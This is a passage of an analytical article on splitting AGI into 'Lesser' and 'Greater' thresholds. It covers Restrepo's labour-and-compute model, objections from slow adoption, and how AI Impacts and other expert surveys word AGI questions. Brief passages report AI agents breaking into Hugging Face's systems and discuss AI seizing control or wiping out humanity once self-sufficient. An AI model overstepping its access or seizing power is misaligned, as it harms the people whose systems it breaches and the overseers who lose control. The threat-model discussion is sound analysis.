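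AI could also be self-sufficient without being Replacement AI, because self-sufficiency doesn't require it to be better or cheaper than people. A population of AIs that needed ten times as much energy as human industry to make each chip would still be self-sufficient if it could keep going. It also wouldn't need to be able to look after children or sell houses. In terms of the removal tests, these AIs would have reached adequacy in the industries that produce and power AI, whereas Replacement AI comes close to supremacy in nearly every industry.

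| Concept | Work it must cover | Must it be as cheap as people? | Must robots and factories already be in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater AGI | Virtually all cognitive work | Yes | No |
| Replacement AI | Almost all cognitive and physical work | Yes, and cheaper | Capable robots must exist, but not in every workplace |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Running itself, getting resources and defending itself | No | Only on the strict reading |
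| Self-sufficient AI population | Everything needed to maintain and copy itself without people | No | Yes |

The last column matters for forecasts because AI could have all the necessary skills while people still built and maintained power stations by hand. If those people died, the AIs might run out of electricity before they could make enough robots. Cotra regards this dependence on actual use as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. She argues that anyone who disagrees with her about that disagrees about the future, not just about a word.

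Cotra's reasoning is most convincing for AI companies, which already use AI heavily and need few permits to change how they write code. It is less convincing for mines and power stations, which take years to build and whose owners may be in less of a hurry. She replies that AI companies could buy or build parts of the supply chain if suppliers moved too slowly, but they would still need robots to work in any mines they bought.

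The newsletter's later post on removal tests explains why she might expect the physical part to go quickly. It suggests that AIs that had taken over AI research could soon learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and manufacture semiconductors. The main work left would be building enough robots and installing AI in enough places. If that is right, the all-labour version of Greater AGI could follow the cognitive-only version within a few years. If robots still needed long trial and error on real building sites, the gap could last for decades, and knowing when one version arrived would be little help in predicting the other.

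Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years. She chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could seize power from people. AIs that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She concedes that the milestone could be hard to recognise. For some time, AIs might do most of the research and robots most of the manufacturing, while a few people still did odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knew whether it could run without them.

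## What crossing each threshold would change

Splitting AGI into two milestones is useful only if different things happen at each. The main reason to expect a difference is that, at the second threshold, the limit on what AI can produce shifts from human time to computing power.

An AI assistant whose work needs checking makes workers more productive, while an AI that can do the job alone adds to the supply of workers. Suppose each of a law firm's ten lawyers can do the work of five with an assistant whose drafts need checking. Together they do the work of fifty, and to do the work of a hundred, the firm has to find ten more lawyers, who take years to train. If the AI could do the job alone, the firm could run more copies, each with all the first one's knowledge, until the firm ran out of computing power or money.

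In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues that AI with a narrower range of abilities than people will remain a tool, but AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the labour pool, or even a new species. This difference is why he considers AGI important. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet, but Todd thinks true AGI could push it far higher, and that automated research could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. He objects to calling present systems AGI because people who hear that AGI is here, and see that the world looks much the same, may decide that it was never going to matter.

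An AI that can do 95% of all work sounds almost as good as one that can do 100%, so it isn't obvious why the last few tasks should make so much difference.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, offers an explanation. He treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

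*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to match one worker. If α is infinite, machines can't do that work at all. AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work, however large it may be. This differs from Greater AGI in two ways. Restrepo includes physical work, on the assumption that computers can control the necessary machines, and he doesn't require AGI to be cheap.

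He divides work into two classes. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so output can't keep rising unless the amount of this work also rises or its price rises without limit. He suggests this class might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can grow forever while the amount of accessory work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests this class might include the arts, fine dining and academic economics.

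Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If only people did an essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and at some point it would be worth using computers for it too. So people and machines would not permanently specialise like two countries that trade, with people keeping some essential job for themselves.

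Suppose output equals the square root of the product of the amount of designing and the amount of checking. There are 100 workers, and one unit of computing power can do as much as one worker. In the first economy, computers can only design, so people do all the checking. In the second, computers can do both. The wage is the extra output from one more worker.

| Units of computing power | Output if people must check | Wage | Output if computers do both | Wage |
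|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,050 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 500,050 | 0.5 |

The first economy resembles one with Lesser AGI. A hundred times as much computing power yields only ten times as much output, because designs pile up faster than people can check them. The shortage of checkers makes each one more valuable, so wages grow as fast as output. In the second economy, which resembles one with Greater AGI, output is half the sum of workers and computing units. One more worker is worth as much as one more unit of computing power, however rich the economy becomes. Workers' share of income falls from 50% in the first row to 1% in the second and 0.01% in the third.

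Restrepo proves that computing power and labour go from multiplying each other to adding up, and that a worker whose job machines can also do earns the value of the computing power she saves. This holds whatever formula first combined the different kinds of work, provided that doubling every input doubles output.

People may keep their jobs for two reasons. Computing power is always limited, so a person who does useful work frees some of it for other purposes. And some accessory work may never be worth automating, because so many people can do it that it pays less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost. Neither reason makes workers important to the economy, and Restrepo writes that nobody would notice if half the population stopped working tomorrow.

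Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. If computing power grows at a rate *g*, output grows at *g*(1 + 1/β), where β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With *g* at 20% a year and β at 2, output grows by 30% a year. This is extraordinary by historical standards, but growth doesn't keep accelerating, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. Faster growth would need AI that also speeds up the production of chips and electricity, which Todd lists as a separate milestone.

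### Assumptions behind the model

Restrepo shows that AGI would leave total wages at least as high as before. If people as a group earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and live as they used to. He admits that the argument fails if the AI economy uses up a limited resource that workers also need, such as land taken for data centres and solar farms.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because "before" means an economy in which computers do no work. In the example, 100 workers with no computers would produce 50 units, or 0.5 each. Once computers can design, and there are 10,000 units of computing power, the same workers earn 5 each. If computers then learn to check, wages drop back to 0.5, a 90% pay cut that is consistent with the guarantee.

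Wages could fall suddenly or gradually, depending on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over one kind of work at a time, from the cheapest to automate to the most expensive. Wages mostly rise during this process, with short, gradual declines. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is lacking, people whose work AI still can't do can earn a large premium, which vanishes when a laboratory works out how to automate that work. Restrepo points out that these workers would owe their high wages to luck. A long period of Lesser AGI that ended in a technical breakthrough would follow this second pattern.

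His results describe where the economy ends up, which could be a long way off. He puts the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The world's computing capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take more than 25 years to match the brains. The comparison is crude, since a program may do a job with far less computation than a brain uses, and companies are now building AI data centres much faster than before. But it suggests that AGI could exist for years before there was enough computing power to replace most people.

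Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human warmth. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human. If some did, and spent a growing share of their income on one, human therapy would be bottleneck work that machines could never take over, and human wages would keep growing.

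Greater AGI alone would not satisfy his assumptions, because it covers only cognitive work. Like the checkers in the first economy, builders and nurses would do work that grows more valuable as everything around it becomes cheap. Office workers would be in the second economy. Total output would still depend on people's manual work until robots could do it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the assumption that AI systems need no guidance. In its model, companies harm the economy if they multiply AI agents without a matching increase in human oversight, because the agents produce "counterfeit utility", work that seems valuable but erodes the capital stock. Restrepo's model is about systems that no longer need oversight, so this objection doesn't really count against it. The 2026 paper describes what would happen if employers treated Lesser AGI as Greater AGI.

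### The objection from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, deny that any level of AI capability would transform the economy by itself. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that steam power alone could not have caused the Industrial Revolution, because the Roman Empire knew of steam power and did not industrialise.

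Narayanan and Kapoor, like Restrepo, believe that bottlenecks limit growth, but they disagree with him about what the bottlenecks are. In Restrepo's model they are kinds of work, so a country with enough computing power can get through all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor mean laws, institutions and politics. These already make it hard to build ordinary infrastructure, and more AI engineers can't speed up a railway that is waiting for planning permission.

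Aschenbrenner expected drop-in remote workers to avoid much of this delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of the idea. They expect that companies will need to experiment carefully before trusting AI with important processes, and that the obstacles will differ by industry. The idea is somewhat plausible for work that people already do remotely, where the software, contracts and instructions exist, but much less plausible for work in a hospital.

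They also argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society shouldn't and won't, so AI can't do that job however capable it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes economic definitions of AGI for combining a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. A company might replace a clerk with a much less intelligent program just because the program is cheap.

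*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) suggests a way to keep these things apart. It distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could do from the share that companies actually hand over to it, after allowing for cost, profit and the difficulty of changing over. Greater AGI concerns the first share, with the cost of running the AI included. To deal with the medical researcher, one could ask what the system would achieve if the law gave it the same permissions as the person it might replace. This makes the definition coherent, but it doesn't make it easy to test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can imitate a real workplace well enough to find out before companies have put AI to work in it. Narayanan's research team at Princeton now studies the factors besides capability that matter in real use, as he explains in *What will be left for us to work on?*

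Separating Lesser AGI from Greater AGI would make it clearer what a company means when it announces AGI, because the company would have to say whether its system still needs people. A country could still take thirty years to absorb either kind, so the distinction doesn't answer the objection about adoption.

### Where the two camps agree

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless accept that something like the second threshold would matter. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that matches the best people at virtually everything while being faster and cheaper. This definition is somewhat stricter than that of Greater AGI.

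Their reasoning is close to the argument about tools and labour supply. Before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over can move on to tasks that it can't do, and these tasks slow down the whole process. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks, so workers would have no tasks left to move to. Both groups agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

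The word "deployed" matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe this will happen. They think no laboratory can build strong AGI on its own, since the system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up its own development first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the same team, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that shortages of data, money and computing power would slow the loop. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way.

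*AI 2027* suggests that if there is a long interval between AI that matches top people in most jobs and AI that matches them in nearly all, AI may stop being a normal technology before the interval ends. The second threshold would then come at the end of the transition rather than the beginning.

Both groups thought it possible that AI would match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's scores on that benchmark in September 2026, described earlier, put this prediction ahead of schedule. Each group can cite the result in support of its view. It shows fast progress, as *AI 2027* predicts, but it hasn't led to widespread job losses, and Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that high scores wouldn't mean a job was easy to automate.

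### Replacing the word

The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She compares it to a cloud of related ideas that looks like a single point from a distance. When AI was far from all of them, the term was good enough to indicate a general direction. Now AI meets some definitions and falls far short of others, so "AGI" makes one person think of a chatbot with a search engine and another think of a machine that could run civilisation. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022.

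Toner wants anyone who means that something will trigger a drastic change to name both the trigger and the change. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as a person could lead to massive, permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could do without people, and conscious AI would deserve different treatment. Splitting AGI in two partly meets Toner's demand, since Greater AGI is close to AI as adaptable as a person and has the same consequence. But the two milestones, though each narrower than AGI, are still vague, and Lesser AGI is much less clearly defined than Greater AGI.

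Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, also compares AGI to a cloud but draws a different lesson. He argues that a vague concept can be useful for planning from a distance but becomes less useful as one gets close. Hikers in a valley can see a cloud on the mountain above them and sensibly pack ropes. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered it.

For his own forecasts, Ord uses a threshold of dramatic changes to civilisation, such as AI becoming able to take over from humanity if its goals were bad, making 50% of people permanently unemployable, or doubling the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans should produce results before then, since the changes would disrupt anything that came to fruition later. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

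A commenter objected that the three examples would probably arrive at different times. He thought AI might not be able to take over until years after the other two, so an honest forecast would need three separate distributions. Another commenter thought the gaps would be short, because AI that had made half of humanity unemployable would surely also be doing AI research very quickly. Who is right depends on whether AI can stay very uneven for years, good enough to do most paid work but still lacking something that people have.

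Ord agreed that his examples were vague and that one could happen without the others, but he couldn't find a precise definition that would serve the same purpose. A question about replacing 99% of remote jobs is easier to settle, but the answer may depend on the last 1%, such as jobs that the law reserves for people, which have little to do with how dangerous or important AI is. Greater AGI has the same weakness, and the qualifier "virtually all" only partly fixes it. Ord's threshold seems better for deciding what to work on, but a narrower one is better for comparing forecasts, because two people who give different dates for "civilisational change" may be thinking of different changes.

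### Firms, young workers and software in 2026

Tawil divides the debate over AI and jobs along two questions: how soon AI will do many tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Statistics from 2026 bear on both questions, but none measures capability directly.

US Census Bureau survey figures, cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), show the share of businesses using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take more than eleven years to reach 90%. Adoption has been gradual over this period, but it may speed up, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. The figure also counts a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to write a notice the same as a bank that has automated a whole department.

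Employment figures show an effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford use payroll records to compare jobs by how much of the work AI can do. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers.

Higher interest rates could also explain some of this gap. Rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back. Young programmers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, would therefore have suffered even without chatbots. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally. That comparison doesn't remove the effect of firms saving money by not hiring beginners,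 which they commonly do with or without AI.

If AI did cause the gap, the pattern fits Lesser AGI better than Greater AGI. An experienced programmer with a good AI assistant no longer needs a junior to write routine code, but her employer still needs her. AI that could do whole jobs would threaten her job too, probably more than the junior's, because her salary is higher.

The clearest evidence that human work still limits output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads showed no corresponding rise. Amdahl's law can account for the gap between coding and releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls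 to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. Some of the extra code may also be worthless, in which case the bottleneck is smaller than this calculation implies.

The missing downloads suggest that users' limited time and attention might remain a constraint even with Greater AGI. An AI that did every part of a software company's work could still produce programs that nobody wanted.

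These figures could mean that AI can't yet replace workers, or that it can and companies have been slow to notice. New businesses can help distinguish the two explanations, because they have no old procedures to change and no staff to dismiss. If only habit kept companies from replacing workers with AI, new firms with hardly any employees should be undercutting established ones wherever work is remote. Andon Labs' café and shop were new businesses, and the basic mistakes their AI managers made suggest that AI's limited capability is still part of the problem.

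### Dangers that don't wait for the second threshold

AI may need to be able to replace workers before it transforms the economy, but it can pose some serious dangers without that ability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should ignore whether AI has crossed an AGI threshold, because AI develops too unevenly for any single point to mark the arrival of AGI. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Hendrycks's later ten-domain score does define such a point, but it measures how closely a system matches a human mind, not how dangerous it is.

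They want policy to depend instead on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. An AI with one of these could threaten a country's security even if it doesn't qualify as AGI because it can't do physical tasks such as folding clothes.

An AI could have expert-level virology skills without being even a Lesser AGI. A program that could guide a terrorist through making a virus would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else and he had to carry out every step himself. Human supervision wouldn't protect anyone in this case, because the terrorist would be the supervisor.

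Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that people can choose to keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have strong reasons not to use it without oversight. But a system skilled at hacking can gain power nobody granted it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The distinction is still useful in practice, because OpenAI was able to respond by restricting what its models could do. The break-in shows that such restrictions must be strong enough to contain the capability.

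Autonomous AI research lies between the two thresholds. It requires AI to replace the staff of one kind of organisation, and a system might do that and still be unable to run a café. Todd thinks autonomous AI research could come before AI can do most other jobs. If it led to rapid improvement in AI, Greater AGI and superintelligence might follow so quickly that anyone who waited for Greater AGI before taking precautions would have almost no time to take them.

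Relying on people to check AI's work creates its own danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officers who use AI to direct military forces could end up clicking "accept, accept, accept" because its recommendations come too fast to consider. A small error could then set off a round of retaliation before anyone stepped in, much as automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. This problem arises at the Lesser AGI stage, when people still need to catch a system's mistakes but can no longer keep up with it.

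Other dangers depend on AI being able to replace people. Most people can't become permanently unemployable while AI still needs them for something essential, because they can sell that work, perhaps at a high price. Wiping out humanity would also be self-defeating for an AI that was not yet self-sufficient, though it might seize control before then and keep power station staff working.

Many precautions make sense whichever danger comes first. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team expect very different things from the next ten years, but in a joint essay for Asterisk they agree that present AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that watch for a secret attempt to automate AI research.

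## How expert surveys ask about the two thresholds

How urgent such precautions are depends partly on how soon each threshold will arrive. Surveys of AI researchers offer one estimate, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that look almost identical.

### The two questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys and gives the exact wording of the two milestones.

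High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than a person could.

Both definitions come with the same two instructions. Respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, surgery would count as automatable even if no hospital had bought such a machine.

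For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. Of these, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. AI Impacts randomly chose which question each person received, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Nobody was asked for both dates, so respondents did not have to reconcile them.

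Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which may not match anyone's opinion. For example, if half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%.

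| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In eight years, the forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away to 18. The forecast date for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed. The FAOL date then moved 66 years earlier by the end of 2024. Such large swings suggest that respondents have no firm idea of when FAOL will come.

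AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents. The answers also predate GPT-5 and every later model, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

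### Why full automation comes so much later

In all four surveys, the FAOL date was more than half a century later than the HLMI date, even though FAOL cannot come after HLMI under the literal definitions. An occupation is made up of tasks, and is even called "the task" in the FAOL definition, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL looks slightly easier, if anything, because it requires only that the machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the FAOL date is later, but they point out several differences between the questions.

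Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. This can't explain much of the gap. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. The FAOL group gave only 10% by 2037. Few AI researchers can have been so pessimistic that they expected disruption to prevent HLMI in two out of every three cases where it would otherwise arrive by 2037, which is what it would take to explain the whole difference.

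In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise another possibility, that "occupation", unlike "task", makes people think of physical work. Other answers in the survey count against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Apart from healthcare, these are mostly desk jobs. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, well before they expected HLMI, so they don't seem to have regarded manual work as the last obstacle.

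The order of the questions may matter more. People who received the FAOL version began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen, so they had one of the hardest cases in mind when they reached the FAOL question. Someone who reads "every task" without this preparation might think of ordinary tasks, such as writing reports and driving vans, and give a date for those.

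The survey contains a hint that people did read "every task" loosely. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to do every task. The difference is small, and only about 250 people answered each question about a single task, so it could be chance. But if people did picture ordinary tasks, the HLMI dates partly describe a weaker milestone than the definition does, one closer to "most" tasks than to all of them. (The forecast for mathematics may also turn out to be far too late. Navier–Stokes is a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI announced its proposed solution three years after the survey.)

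Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction, which is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording explicitly rules out. Language models drafted most of that report, and the researchers who checked it missed the error. If many respondents made the same mistake, the FAOL date includes however many decades they expected companies to take to deploy the machines.

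Respondents may also think of different kinds of difficulty when they read "task" than when they read "occupation". A task sounds like something with instructions and an end, while an occupation includes noticing what needs doing next and remembering what happened last year. Those are tasks too, so a literal reader would include them in HLMI, but they are easy to forget when they aren't listed.

The most likely causes seem to be that respondents have just been thinking about the hardest occupation to automate and that they confuse feasibility with adoption, but the published results don't show how much either contributes. AI Impacts could test the first by asking some respondents for an FAOL date without the earlier questions.

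Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared to 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This suggests that the FAOL date comes from something other than the pace of progress that researchers see in their own work. It doesn't show that HLMI is the better forecast, since a single area can reach human level long before all of them do.

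### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question affects the answers even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are mathematically equivalent because each gives three points on the same curve.

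In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while those who named probabilities expected it within 34 years. The same pattern had appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The results may differ partly because people avoid giving high probabilities to things they are unsure about. A researcher might name 2040 as the year with even odds of HLMI, yet answer 30% if asked for the chance of HLMI by 2043. She wouldn't notice the contradiction, because each respondent saw only one form of question throughout the survey.

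The method of combining answers also affects the result. Suppose five people give HLMI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 85% and 90% chance by a certain year. The mean is 42%, but the median is 20%. Using medians gives little weight to a confident minority, whether its probabilities are high or low. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023 and used medians, which gave a date of 2073. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

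The trend is more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts has used much the same questions and methods each time, so any bias they introduce should be similar across surveys. Wording therefore probably doesn't explain the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

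### What the surveys leave out

HLMI and FAOL are both stricter than Greater AGI. Both include physical work, and both require machines to do everything rather than virtually everything. They also require machines to be better than human workers, whereas a system can replace people if it is only as good. A system that met either definition as written would already have passed the threshold for Greater AGI, possibly many years before.

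The surveys don't isolate independence either. "Unaided" means without human help, but the definitions combine this requirement with breadth, quality, price and physical skill. One researcher might expect AI to work unsupervised by 2030 and cheap robots to arrive in 2042. Another might expect the robots by 2035 but reliable unsupervised work only in 2042. Both would give 2042 for HLMI, although they disagree about when AI could replace office staff.

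No survey question covers AI that does most cognitive work while people check it. The closest question in the 2023 survey was whether some AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, which about 81% of respondents thought likely or very likely. This question is about breadth and doesn't mention independence, but it covers only conversation.

An older survey came closer to separating the two thresholds by asking what percentage of the tasks that humans were then paid to do could be done by AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to do 60% in ten years. The median forecasts gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of them in 25 years, and even odds that it would be able to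 do 99% in 50 years.

On these figures, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. If "most" work means 60% and "virtually all" means 99%, the respondents expected about 40 years between the two thresholds, from 2028 to 2068. The tasks included manual ones, so the interval might be shorter for cognitive work alone. The dates are also too old to take seriously as forecasts, because the survey predates the common use of large language models. Asking about several percentages is still a good idea, because it shows how much a date depends on the last few tasks.

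A survey that used a much easier definition got much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% within three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI around the end of the decade. This definition is close to Lesser AGI, because it requires "a wide range" of tasks rather than all of them and doesn't mention replacing anyone. The sample is small and was surveyed almost two years after the latest AI Impacts sample, so the definition doesn't account for the whole difference.

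### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys the same people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

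A panel's answers about AGI are easy to misread, even when the question is precise. Suppose a panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms four out of five professionals in every desk occupation. The typical panellist gives it a 70% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2045.

This panellist's overall chance for 2045 is only 35%, though a newspaper might report that experts expect AGI in that year. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys aren't conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2045 figure.

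The invented definition also requires better work than Greater AGI does, since a system could replace most professionals without outperforming four out of five of them. The word "every" makes the test even harder, because a system that beat excellent professionals in all occupations except simultaneous interpreting would not count as AGI. Greater AGI would presumably come first, unless low cost is the last thing AI achieves.

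Nobody has a test that covers every occupation, so a survey might instead ask when most of the panel will agree that AI has met the definition. This is practical, but people may still disagree after AI has met it. An expert who expected AI to qualify in 2040, but most of the panel to accept this only in 2045, would have to answer 2045. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that such delays could be long.

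### The dispute over slow progress

The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with wording in 2025, when it asked its panel to compare three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, as the institute summarised it, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

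A critic objected that even the slow scenario described rapid progress. In it, AI could largely automate the work of research assistants, software engineers, novelists, travel agents and others, and occasionally produced new solutions to difficult problems. He thought this sounded like AGI or something close to it. Someone who expected much less progress by 2030 would still have had to choose the slow scenario.

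Another reader, who didn't work for the institute, took the same text to mean that AI would do some of the tasks in these jobs without fully replacing the people who held them. On his reading, the slow scenario is at most Lesser AGI, while on the critic's reading, AI has replaced workers in several occupations. The phrase "largely automate" fits both readings because it doesn't specify whether the remaining work still needs a person.

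The panellists' views varied just as much. One thought that even the moderate scenario was achievable with existing technology, if companies integrated it properly. Another chose the moderate scenario because, if METR's time horizons kept growing, AI would be able to do software projects by 2030 that take people weeks or months.

The defender argued that respondents didn't find the slow scenario too demanding, because it received only 28% of the weight. The critic replied that if it had received 95%, people could have said that respondents weren't misled by the wording, so no result could count as evidence of a problem. The critic was right that the answers alone can't show how people understood the scenarios. The defender agreed that the question could have been better, perhaps with an extra option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

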